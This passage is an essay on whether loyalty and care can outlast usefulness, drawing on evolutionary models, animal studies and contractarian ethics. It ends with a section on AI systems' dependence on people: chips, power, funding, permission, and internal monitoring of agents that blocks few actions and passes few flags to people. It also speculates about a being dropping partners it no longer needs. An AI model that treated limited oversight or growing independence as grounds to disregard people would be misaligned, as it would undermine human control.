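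The argument fails if nobody can tell who is loyal, because a cheat would then find partners as easily as an honest person and would also profit from cheating. Frank thought that blushes, expressions and tones of voice reveal who is loyal because they are hard to fake. In 1993 he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported an experiment in which small groups of strangers talked for up to half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma in private. About 57 per cent of the players whom others expected to defect did so, compared with about 26 per cent of all players. People can therefore judge strangers better than chance, though far from perfectly, and they may learn more from half an hour's talk than from a face.

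Frank also explains why cheats never disappear. Suppose two honest partners get 4 each, a cheat gets 6 from an honest partner who gets 0, and two cheats get 2 each. An honest person who gives up 1 to check strangers' characters can find an honest partner and end up with 3. One who doesn't check gets, on average, 4 times the share of honest people in the population. Once that share passes three-quarters, honest people do better by not checking, so they stop, and cheats prosper. Below three-quarters, honest people check and pair up with each other, so the cheats are left with one another and get 2 each.

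Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, credits Frank, along with Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, with starting the formal study of which preferences natural selection favours. In these models, creatures inherit their preferences and act on them, but their number of offspring depends on their material gains. In one of the games Alger analyses, a player gets (m + ky)x − x², where x is the player's effort and y is the partner's. The number k measures how much one partner's effort raises the return on the other's.

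Let m be 10 and k be ½, so that the two work better as a team. If both are selfish, each puts in 6.67 units of effort and gets 44.4. Now suppose a rare altruist appears, who counts a partner's gain as worth a third of her own. She puts in 7.27. Her selfish partner sees that she will work hard, which makes his effort more worthwhile, so he raises it to 6.82. She ends up with 44.6, slightly more than each person in a selfish pair gets. Her partner gets even more, but while altruists are rare, few selfish people have one as a partner. Altruism can therefore spread, and two altruists paired with each other get 46.9 each.

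Whether altruism then survives depends on whether altruists can recognise a selfish newcomer. If they can, they put in less effort with him than with one another, and he gets 46.5, which is less than they get. If they can't, they put in their full 7.5, he gets 47.3, and selfishness spreads. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual cheating when both would gain from cooperating. When players can't observe them, a stable outcome must be one in which neither could gain materially by acting differently, so in a one-off prisoner's dilemma neither cooperates.

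Visible motives can also favour spite. Alger considers two people fishing in the same lake, where each one's effort reduces the other's catch. With k at −½, two selfish fishers get 16 each. A spiteful fisher, who is pleased by the other's losses, fishes harder. The other expects this and fishes less, so the spiteful one gets about 16.02. This tiny advantage is enough for spite to spread. Hume's merchants and rival tradesmen fit this pattern well, since the merchants gain from each other's success and the rivals lose by it.

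Alger's models pair people at random, whereas Frank's cook and manager choose each other. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that such models are incomplete unless they include how preferences affect who pairs with whom. Partner choice should strengthen Frank's case, because it lets loyal people avoid cheats.

Likeness may matter here, because people can read a blush from their own experience of blushing but have no such experience to help them read a honeyguide or a machine. Very different beings would have to rely on each other's past behaviour. A good record takes time to build, and a patient cheat could build one before a single large betrayal.

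### Not knowing whether you will meet again

Delton and Krasnow (2014) use a story to compare two mistakes. At an airport, you refuse a stranger's suggestion to share a cab because you expect never to see him again, but he turns out to chair the department where you hoped to get a job. Being generous to someone you never meet again wastes a little money, while snubbing someone you do meet again may lose you years of benefits.

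Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated how this imbalance might affect evolution. In each of 10,000 generations, 500 agents met in pairs and played the prisoner's dilemma, some pairs once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw an imperfect clue about whether its pair would play once or repeatedly. It then either refused to help throughout or played tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. Agents that gained more tended to leave more offspring.

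Suppose that helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the partner 3, and that lasting relationships average ten meetings. Your partner helps first and will continue for as long as you do. The clue suggests that you won't meet again, but there is a 16 per cent chance that it is wrong. If you help and never meet again, you lose 1 compared with refusing. If you refuse and would have met again, you get 3 once instead of a net 2 at each of ten meetings, so you lose 17. On average, helping gains you 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1, or about 1.9. Helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again exceeds 1 in 18. Some partners won't return help even in a lasting relationship, but with a 16 per cent chance of meeting again, helping is still worthwhile if slightly more than a third of partners would return it.

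The simulated agents evolved accordingly. With the figures above, agents that judged a meeting to be a one-off still helped 96 per cent of the time. This fell to 87 per cent when lasting relationships averaged five meetings. When relationships averaged ten meetings and a better clue cut the chance of error to 7 per cent, agents still helped 47 per cent of the time. Generosity mostly failed to evolve only where relationships were so short and benefits so small that reciprocity itself would hardly have been worthwhile.

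Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, raise two objections. First, they show that selection in this model produces agents that behave as an unbiased, rational agent would. In the calculation above, for example, someone who cared only about their own gain would also help the stranger. Second, the model's agents can't change course when they learn how long a relationship will last. When Zimmermann and Efferson relax this restriction, generosity in one-off meetings no longer reliably evolves.

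Suppose you are more flexible, so you hold back at the first meeting, help at the second if there is one, and accept it when your partner retaliates once. Over ten meetings you get 3, then lose 1, then get 2 at each of the remaining eight, for a total of 18. Helping from the start would have brought you 20, so holding back by mistake now loses you only 2. Since 0.16 × 2 is less than 0.84 × 1, holding back is better. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, likewise found that the original result reverses once agents can forgive and repent.

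In a reply to two critics, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argued that people are also unsure which meeting will be the last, so selection should still generally favour generosity. This is plausible, but the amount of generosity clearly depends on how flexible the agents are. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) discusses another explanation for kindness to strangers, the theory that cooperative groups outcompeted others.

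Even if the model is right, it may not produce care. Delton and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution changed how much evidence they needed before concluding that a meeting was a one-off. These agents helped in about 60 per cent of one-off meetings because they still believed they would meet again. People built like this would help in the hope of repayment rather than out of care.

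Someone who helps a stranger she believes she will never see again comes closer to care for its own sake. Most players in experiments say they believe the experimenter when told that a game is a one-off, but Delton and colleagues point out that what players report may differ from the judgement that guides their behaviour. Even if selection gave people a motive to be generous when they see no prospect of gain, as Delton and colleagues suggest it may have, that motive could still be care.

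Uncertainty has limits as an explanation, though, because nothing in the model favours helping once the chance of a return is close to zero. Delton and colleagues note that two people may always meet again while both are alive. The chance that a deaf old collie will go back to work is much smaller, so a farmer who keeps feeding it must have a motive that doesn't depend on the chance of a return.

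### When the means becomes the end

A motive may also change within one life. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observes that money is originally worth only what it will buy, but people come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it may keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. He thinks virtue can become an end in the same way. We first value it because it brings pleasure and protects us from pain, but we come to associate it with these benefits so closely that we feel it to be good in itself.

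In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport built a theory around the idea that a motive can become independent of the purpose it first served. He called this the functional autonomy of motives. A craftsman may go on doing careful work when his income no longer depends on it. Allport also describes a mother who didn't want her child and at first looks after it only because she fears the neighbours or the law, or hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child through the daily work of looking after it, and in later years none of her first motives may remain.

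Allport's mother is a better model for the farmer and her dog than Mill's miser, because she comes to want what is good for the child, while the miser only wants to have money. Looking after someone well means noticing when they are hungry or in pain, and this attention may turn a useful task into concern. That would also fit the Japanese experiment in which participants became generous towards people they had got to know, even with nothing to gain. But Allport used the mother as an illustration and didn't measure her case, and she may have had a parental disposition from the start that needed only time with the child to appear.

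Experiments on rats show that behaviour can outlive its purpose without any concern behind it. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with illness. Rats with little training pressed the lever less afterwards, while heavily trained rats kept pressing for something they no longer wanted. Mill had noticed that people, too, may pursue a purpose from habit after the desire behind it has faded. A farmer might fill her deaf collie's bowl every morning from habit. But if the dog stopped eating, a farmer who cared would try something else, while one acting from habit would keep filling the bowl.

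It is also hard to predict which motives will become independent. Many people who work only for the wages, for example, stop the week they retire. One clue comes from learning experiments, in which animals rewarded only some of the time usually persist longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. When rewards have always been irregular, a long gap is weak evidence that they have ended. Uncertainty about whether rewards have ended may therefore keep behaviour going within a single life as well as over generations.

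### Vampire bats after captivity

Vampire bats can be used to test whether bonds outlast the setting in which they formed. They feed on blood and may starve after two or three nights without a meal, but a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a hungry companion, even an unrelated one. For *Vampire Bats that Cooperate in the Lab Maintain Their Social Networks*, Ripperger, Carter and colleagues (2019) caught wild females in Panama and kept them and their captive-born young together for 22 months. They repeatedly withheld food from individual bats so that others would feed and groom them.

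The researchers then fitted 23 of these bats with small sensors and released them into the hollow tree where they had caught the adults. About 200 bats had lived there. They put the same sensors on 27 females that had stayed in the wild and recorded which bats roosted near each other for eight days. On average, two released bats spent 26 per cent of the time near each other, compared with 19 per cent for two wild bats. Pairs that had groomed or fed each other more in captivity also tended to roost closer together, even after the researchers accounted for kinship. This link was weak, with close contact having a correlation of 0.18 with grooming and 0.15 with food sharing, where 1 would be a perfect match.

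Some strong bonds broke. The bond between mother and daughter is among the strongest in this species, but all six bats born in captivity had left the tree by the sixth night. The colony may have rejected some of them, since at least one had fresh bite marks, or they may have tried to fly back to where they were born. About a quarter of the wild-born adults left too. In idw's press release *Social bonds of food-sharing vampire bats persist from the lab* (2019), Gerald Carter, one of the researchers, compared the bats' bonds to friendships formed in a college dormitory, some of which last after college while others fade.

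Ripperger and colleagues conclude that the bonds depended on both the bats' past together and their present surroundings. But releasing the bats changed their setting without ending their need for help. A bat in a tree still risks starving, so a companion that fed it in captivity is worth staying near. The sensors also recorded only where the bats roosted, not whether they kept feeding each other. The study is good evidence that a social preference can survive a sudden change of surroundings, but it doesn't show that the preference would outlast the companion's usefulness.

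### What lets care outlive need?

When concern outlives need, feelings have changed more slowly than circumstances. The handlers who wanted to bring their dogs home from Vietnam still loved them when their tours ended. But this delay also needs explaining, because a creature that abandoned partners as soon as they stopped being useful would save food and effort.

Care that outlasts need can evolve for two reasons. A partner who seems finished may recover, so a creature that gives up too early sometimes loses a valuable companion. And if others can see how a creature treats partners who are no longer useful, the disloyal will struggle to find new partners. Where these advantages are large enough, selection can favour attachments that persist after a partner stops being useful, even though some of those partners never recover. The deaf collie then benefits from a disposition that evolved because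 it helped its bearers in other cases.

A being that could read its situation exactly would know which meetings were the last and which partners would never be useful again. It could drop those partners and stay loyal to the rest without ever dropping one it would need later, so uncertainty would give it no reason to be generous. If it could also calculate easily, it would have less use for feelings as shortcuts. It would still have Frank's reason for loyalty, but only while it needed partners who could see its disposition.

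A being that could rewrite its own motives could change them quickly. Its affection might be entirely sincere and still end on the day it decided that affection no longer benefited it. Even if others saw its present motives clearly, they couldn't rely on those motives unless they also knew the being would keep them.

But being able to change a motive isn't a reason to change it. Allport's mother, once she loved her child, wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent, even if it would make her life easier, because she would then stop looking after someone who mattered to her. A being that had come to care about its partners for their own sake could have the same reason to leave its motives alone, or even to bind itself to keep them while it still needed its partners. If it had only ever valued its partners for what they supplied, it would have no such reason once it could do without them.

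## Does a morality of mutual need leave out those with nothing to offer?

A farmer who stops feeding her collie when it goes deaf may lack affection for it, but whether she also wrongs it depends on what she owes it. Some philosophers have argued that we owe others fair treatment because we and they need each other. It is hard to see how mutual need could give the farmer any duty to a dog that can no longer work.

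### Hume's powerless creatures

In "Of Justice", from his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, gets all its authority from its usefulness. He imagines circumstances in which these rules would be useless and concludes that they would no longer bind us. When something is as plentiful as air, nobody treats it as property. If people loved everyone else as much as themselves, they would need no fences or contracts, and Hume thinks close families already come near to this. After a shipwreck, people may take whatever keeps them alive, and a good man who falls among ruffians may defend himself with anybody's sword.

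Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up anything we wanted, and our kindness would be their only protection. Rules of justice would be useless because ignoring them would cause no inconvenience.

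Hume must mean "no inconvenience" to us. The creatures would suffer a great deal of it, and a rule that protected their belongings would be very useful to them. His conclusion follows only if their interests don't count when we ask whether a rule is useful. He says that our dealings with them wouldn't be a society, because a society requires some degree of equality, but he doesn't explain why anyone's interests should stop counting because they are weak.

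Hume's real examples are also awkward for his view. He writes that animals are plainly in this position, and that Europeans were tempted to imagine American Indians were too, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" towards them. In many nations men have reduced women to something like slavery, although Hume thinks women usually win a share of rights through charm and skill. So the strong may misjudge who is weak, and in the American case the humanity that was supposed to protect the weak failed along with justice.

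On Hume's account, being needed gives a creature a claim to justice only if it can refuse, leave or fight back. His readers relied on horses to plough their fields and pull their coaches, yet he counts horses, like all other animals, among the powerless. An owner could take a horse's work without its agreement.

Hume does expect justice to spread. When families join together or societies trade, they extend their rules to one another as they discover how useful this is. By the same reasoning, justice between two societies would weaken if they stopped being useful to each other.

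### Gauthier's agreement

The philosopher David Gauthier built a modern theory along these lines in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wants to show that people who don't care about each other's interests would still have reason to accept moral limits on what they do. *Contemporary Political Theory* (Farrelly 2004) reprints the pages in which he outlines the theory.

Gauthier contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever brings her the most, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps to mutually beneficial agreements even when cheating would bring her more, as long as she expects the other person to keep to them too. Constrained maximisers can cooperate with each other in situations where nobody would trust a straightforward maximiser. Frank used a similar idea to explain how loyal feelings might have evolved, whereas Gauthier uses it to argue that a self-interested person has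 good reason to become trustworthy.

Frank's payoffs can show when constrained maximisers do better than cheats: two cooperators get 4 each, two cheats get 2 each, and a cheat who exploits a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and mistake a cheat for one of themselves 20 per cent of the time. They average 2.6, and the cheats average 2.4. If these rates are 70 and 30 per cent instead, they average 2.4 and the cheats average 2.6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, many critics doubt that Gauthier has shown it to be rational for people to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them.

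Gauthier also works out how rational people would divide what they gain by cooperating. He divides each person's gain from a proposed agreement by the most that person could have gained. The fair agreement makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. Suppose a weaver earns 10 alone, a merchant earns 20 alone, and together they earn 60. Cooperation adds 30, which is also the most either could gain, so each should gain 15. Under a rule Gauthier calls the proviso, neither may improve their starting position by first robbing the other, because nobody willingly keeps an agreement that begins with a theft.

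Suppose a third person asks to join, and her upkeep would take more than her work would add. The weaver and the merchant would have less to divide, so they have no reason to let her in. The proviso doesn't protect her either, because Gauthier holds that it applies only among beings who can hope to cooperate for mutual benefit. In 2013 he stopped treating the agreement as a bargain, but he still measured each person's share by what cooperation could bring them, so someone with nothing to add would still have no claim.

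Gauthier accepts these consequences. People benefit from horses, he writes, but don't cooperate with them. A much stronger party may gain most by coercing a weaker one, and would then have no reason to refrain. He worries that medicine makes it possible to transfer more and more to people who lower the average level of well-being. By this he means people with disabilities whose care will always take more than they can produce, and not the old, who have already earned their care by working.

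Gauthier's remark about the old shows that a duty based on exchange can continue after someone stops being useful, since a retired deckhand may have earned his pension. The deaf collie also worked for ten years, but it never entered into an agreement, so under his theory the farmer had no moral duty to feed it even when it was working.

### Rights that don't depend on usefulness

The philosopher Allen Buchanan attacked this kind of theory in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). On a subject-centred view, people have basic rights because of something about themselves, such as their needs, rather than their ability to help or harm others. Buchanan points out that if only possible contributors had moral rights, we would violate nobody's rights by using people who can't contribute in experiments on pain, or by coating them in bronze to make lifelike statues.

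He distinguishes this from the much milder claim that those who make something together have a special right to share it. A fishing crew can fairly divide the catch among those who went to sea, but it doesn't follow that a paralysed neighbour has no right to eat.

A defender of Gauthier could answer that horror at the bronze statues doesn't prove that a self-interested person has reason to respect everyone's rights. That reply is less effective against Buchanan's other argument, that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to manage written contracts, yet could hunt and gather as well as anyone. Complicated rules bring larger gains to those who can follow them but exclude those who can't. Choosing the rules therefore means deciding whose interests count for more, which is a question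 of justice. A theory that covers only what contributors owe one another gives us no way to judge whether the rules exclude others unjustly.

Employers can help some of those others contribute through modest changes, such as ramps, flexible hours or texts in several formats. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) also notes that needs conflict and that some impairments remain limiting in any surroundings. No set of rules would therefore make everyone a net contributor.

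In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse the question of who chooses a society's principles with the question of whom those principles are for. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to negotiate anything, but the principles could still be for her. Nussbaum proposes that justice should secure for everyone a decent level of certain capabilities, including health, play, friendship and some control over one's surroundings. She extends this to animals, which she thinks have a claim to live the kind of life in which their species flourishes.

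Nussbaum's theory gives the deaf collie a direct claim on people, but it makes conflicts harder to avoid, because a tiger flourishes by hunting and a gazelle flourishes by escaping. She mentions a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope in place of live prey, but this doesn't solve the problem for tigers outside zoos.

### Can reciprocity include them after all?

In the best-known reply from the reciprocity side, *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, Becker (2005) argues that self-interested people would have reason to include most disabled people and everyone who cares for them. When rehabilitation or a better-designed workplace enables someone to cooperate, there is more for everyone to share. For people who will never be able to contribute, he proposes social insurance that would give a dignified standard of care to anyone who needed it. Healthy people would have reason to join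 because they might need it themselves.

The insurance works better for those who may become disabled than for those who already are. Take a town of 1,000 people, 10 of whom need care that costs £30,000 a year, while another 10 will need it later but don't know it yet. The 990 healthy people could insure themselves alone for about £300 each. A scheme that covered everyone at the same price would charge them £600 each. Self-interest gives them no reason to pay the extra £300 unless they must choose without knowing whether they are already disabled. A theorist can add that condition on grounds of fairness, but Gauthier wanted to derive fairness from self-interest.

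Someone who can't bargain might still gain protection through someone who can. The philosopher Andrew Cohen suggests that Bob could refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Such agreements could protect many disabled people whose families love them. But Rosko is safe only because Bob already cares about him, and a stray has no one to bargain for it. Jane may also insist that her duties to Rosko give way whenever they conflict with her own plans.

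In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) argue that critics have overlooked one contribution dependent people can make, which is helping to build trust. Cooperation takes fewer resources where people trust each other, because they need to do less to enforce agreements. Someone who depends on others for care helps to build that trust when she puts aside the fear that they will betray her. On this view, her vulnerability helps her to contribute. It is less clear that a person too disabled to understand betrayal could contribute in the same way.

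In *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), the political theorist Andrew Lister argues that the purpose of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. Someone who could do their part and refuses fails to treat others as equals, but a severely disabled person who produces nothing does not. Our duty to share therefore depends on others reciprocating if they are able. Lister adds that some duties don't depend on reciprocity, such as the duty to save a drowning man if you can easily do so, even if he wouldn't have saved you.

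This is the most humane of the replies, but it succeeds by giving up the aim of persuading someone who is indifferent to others. A person has reason to accept Lister's terms if they already want to live among equals, but not if they want only the gains from cooperation. The argument is also hard to extend to a collie, which can't recognise anyone as an equal.

### Dependence without exchange

Other philosophers agree that morality begins with dependence but don't think of morality as a trade between independent adults. Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe disabilities, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that every adult was once a helpless child whom someone looked after. People who look after others find it hard to bargain as equals because they have to put someone else's needs before their own. They then come to depend on others for money and support.

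Kittay calls her principle *doulia*, after the doula, a woman who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby gives the doula nothing in return, and the mother may never give her anything either. Kittay thinks society owes carers the same kind of support. Her principle keeps something of reciprocity, since we all received care before we could earn it and owe care in return, but we usually give it to someone other than the person who cared for us.

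Alasdair MacIntyre reaches a similar view in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He holds that people live in networks of giving and receiving, in which nobody can match what they give to what they got. We receive help from parents and teachers and owe it to children, the sick and the old, some of whom will never give anything back. He considers admitting one's dependence a virtue, and thinks moral philosophers have neglected this virtue because they usually imagine a healthy adult.

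Both arguments rely on experiences that all human beings share. They give a healthy adult a reason to see herself in a helpless person, since she has been helpless and probably will be again. They would give less reason to a being that had never been helpless and never expected to be.

Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that special duties can arise without this shared history. He thinks we have special duties to children, friends and clients because they are especially vulnerable to what we do, though people commonly attribute these duties to promises or choices. The more our actions can affect someone's interests, the stronger our duty to protect those interests. This explains why a stranger who has promised nothing must rescue a child from a pond if nobody else is there.

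Vulnerability alone can't create a duty of care, though. A tick is entirely at the mercy of the person removing it, but few people think this creates a duty to the tick. Goodin has to assume that the vulnerable party has interests that matter morally, so his principle needs support from a view like Buchanan's or Nussbaum's. Giving the strong more responsibility for the weak may also give them more control. Goodin recognises this danger, and thinks we should both protect dependent people and reduce the kinds of dependence that others can exploit. Such dependence is worst when someone needs something vital, can get it from only one source, and has to rely on that source's goodwill.

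### Animals that people made dependent

A pet dog is in that position. In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), Mary Midgley observes that human communities have always included animals. People could tame dogs, horses and cattle because these animals were already social and could learn to read human signals and form bonds with particular people. She calls this a mixed community. She argues that belonging to it is part of what gives animals a claim on us, and that people's sympathy for animals is an ordinary part of social life, not a sentimental mistake.

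Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka turn this into a political theory in *Zoopolis* (2011). They hold that every animal that can feel has basic rights, such as the right not to be killed for food, whatever its relationship with people. Further duties depend on the relationship. People should mostly leave wild animals to run their own lives. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals are fellow citizens, because people bred them to live in human society and took away their other ways of living. These animals would have a right to medical care, and people who know them well would interpret what they want, much as carers do for people with severe cognitive disabilities. A dog could still herd sheep if it enjoyed the work, but it wouldn't have to work to keep its citizenship.

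The legal scholar Gary Francione concludes instead from the same history that people did wrong by making animals so dependent, and that we should look after those now alive but breed no more of them. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that this treats dependence as degrading, when everyone is dependent to some extent. They also object to the control people would need to exert to stop these animals from reproducing altogether. Their reply is more convincing for dogs that can live well with people than for breeds such as pugs that struggle to breathe.

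### Whose alternatives matter?

On an exchange view, the farmer loses any reason she had to look after her collie when it goes deaf and stops being useful, apart from obligations she has agreed to. On Goodin's view, her duty grows, because a deaf dog has more trouble looking after itself.

The two approaches also differ on whose replacement matters. An exchange view gives the farmer less reason to keep the dog if she can easily buy another. Goodin asks instead whether the dog could find someone else to look after it. On his view, if a neighbour who used to feed the dog moves away, the farmer's duty becomes stronger, even though the dog is worth no more to her.

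American farmers faced the same choice when tractors replaced their horses. Under Gauthier's theory, sending healthy horses to slaughter was not unjust, because horses were never parties to any agreement. Donaldson and Kymlicka would say that people who had made horses dependent owed them a retirement. Neither theory clearly requires farmers to breed more foals.

The exchange theories do have the advantage of addressing people who don't care about anyone else. Gauthier tries to give such people a reason to behave well, and he may succeed where both sides can help or harm each other. Goodin, Kittay, and Donaldson and Kymlicka explain why the strong should protect those who can do nothing for them. But their arguments won't persuade a farmer who doesn't care about her deaf dog and doesn't mind wronging it. The dog would then need a law to protect it, and people who cared enough to enforce that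 law.

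## What do AI systems need from people, and is the need theirs?

A collie goes hungry without food. A language model also needs electricity, but it is much less clear that losing power is bad for the model. Anyone who expects AI systems to care for people because the systems need them has to show that people supply something the systems can't get for themselves, and that the systems have some interest in getting it.

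Current AI systems run on chips and electricity, in buildings that people put up and repair. They also need money, training data, research labour and permission to run. AI now does much of the research labour but almost none of the physical work.

### Building the next model

The most detailed figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain.

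In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked with no person involved in none of the areas measured. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

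People still mostly choose what AI systems work on. In one project, Anthropic's researchers asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two of them closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

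Anthropic also asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, and rated the best model's above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

Anthropic produced all these figures itself, and they favour a product it sells. In October it raised its figure for code to more than 90 per cent in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't define a "contribution" to the code, and that the company admits outsiders haven't verified several of its operating figures. Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus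 called the June publication a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster, not a system improving itself.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which researchers used mainly as an assistant. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

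Checking the work of AI systems is becoming the main human job. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that by August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were running for six times as long as the employees worked. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week. That gives the company a reason to hand checking over to AI too, and an automated reviewer already reads every proposed change to its code.

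### Chips, electricity and repair

Nothing similar has happened in the physical supply of computing. Anthropic relies heavily on advanced chips from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and on electricity and water supplies that it doesn't control. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists these among the company's main business risks. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that efforts to make such chips elsewhere are at an early stage, and that if a large data centre failed, the company's other sites might not be able to replace it. Chip factories are highly automated, with vehicles on overhead tracks carrying the silicon between machines, but TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people.

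Software can already work around many breakdowns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta training run on 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Roughly half the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. Even if each of those faults had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 8 per cent of its chips a year, and some two-fifths would still work after ten years. Without staff, the power and cooling would probably fail long before then.

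A population of AI systems would need much more than spare chips to sustain itself. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The robots would have to work the mines and refineries, build the machines that make chips, and repair and replace one another. If they couldn't do even one of these jobs, people would still be necessary, at least until stocks ran out.

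AI independence is the share of its productive power that an AI population would keep if people stopped contributing. It is probably close to zero today, even though Claude does 26 per cent of research work, because a model that writes all its own code still produces nothing without electricity. This could change faster than the present state of robotics suggests. Anthropic thinks capable robots might quickly follow AI that can improve itself, but it also allows that chip production and the power grid may be what limits progress.

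### Data, money and permission

Claude now generates some of its successors' training data, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), artificial text is still not replacing human writing in the first stage of training. Developers already have much of that writing, though, so if everyone stopped writing tomorrow, their models would go out of date only gradually.

AI systems need continued funding. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion over the long term, mostly on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Its revenue from July to September 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year and growing quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments lower, at roughly $800 billion, and the cash in hand at $131 billion, which would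 cover little more than a year of such spending. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave whenever they like.

Governments and companies can also withdraw an AI system's permission to run. In 2026 Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its best models. The only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, according to Jan Karstens, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

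Day to day, software gives agents most of their permission to act. In August, about 30,000 agents ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A monitoring program checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them reach a person. People can still turn the agents off, but they see very little of what the agents do.

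### Three ways to need something

A farmer's quad bike would stop if she didn't fill it with petrol, so in a causal sense it depends on her as much as her collie does. But running out of petrol isn't bad for the bike. The collie has a stake in the farmer's welfare, since it does worse when she does. It also feels its need, as hunger or as distress when she leaves.

Depending on people does not by itself give a system a reason to care about them. Hume's merchant was glad when his partner did well because he shared in the profits, but a machine with nothing to gain or lose has no such reason to be glad. If a model has no interest in continuing, it is like a quad bike in this respect, however many people are needed to keep the model running.

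Most of the needs listed above also belong to the company. Anthropic could go bankrupt if its customers left, but Claude has no debts. Unlike a dog, a model can be shut off for a year and then run again with nothing lost, because it is a file of numbers that doesn't decay when the power is off. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the files of every model it had released to the public for as long as the company exists.

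Soybeans and their root bacteria, though, have a stake in each other without having feelings. Lo and Zhao extend this point to lineages of AI models, which may rely on people to restore them after a failure that hits every copy at once. Models that people restore and copy become more common, even if no model wants to be copied. A lineage could therefore have a stake in people even if no system in it felt a need for them.

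### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think a machine would have to be vulnerable before anything could matter to it. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits it can survive. On their account, an animal senses through its feelings how well this is going, which gives it a reason to prefer one action to another. They propose robots made of soft materials full of sensors, which could be damaged and would have to keep themselves in working order. Such a robot's own survival would depend on what it did, and they think it might develop an equivalent of feeling.

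A thermostat also keeps a temperature within limits, and few people think it feels cold. Man and Damasio could answer that a thermostat regulates the room, not itself. But even a robot that monitored and repaired its own skin might feel nothing, and there is no agreed test for whether it does.

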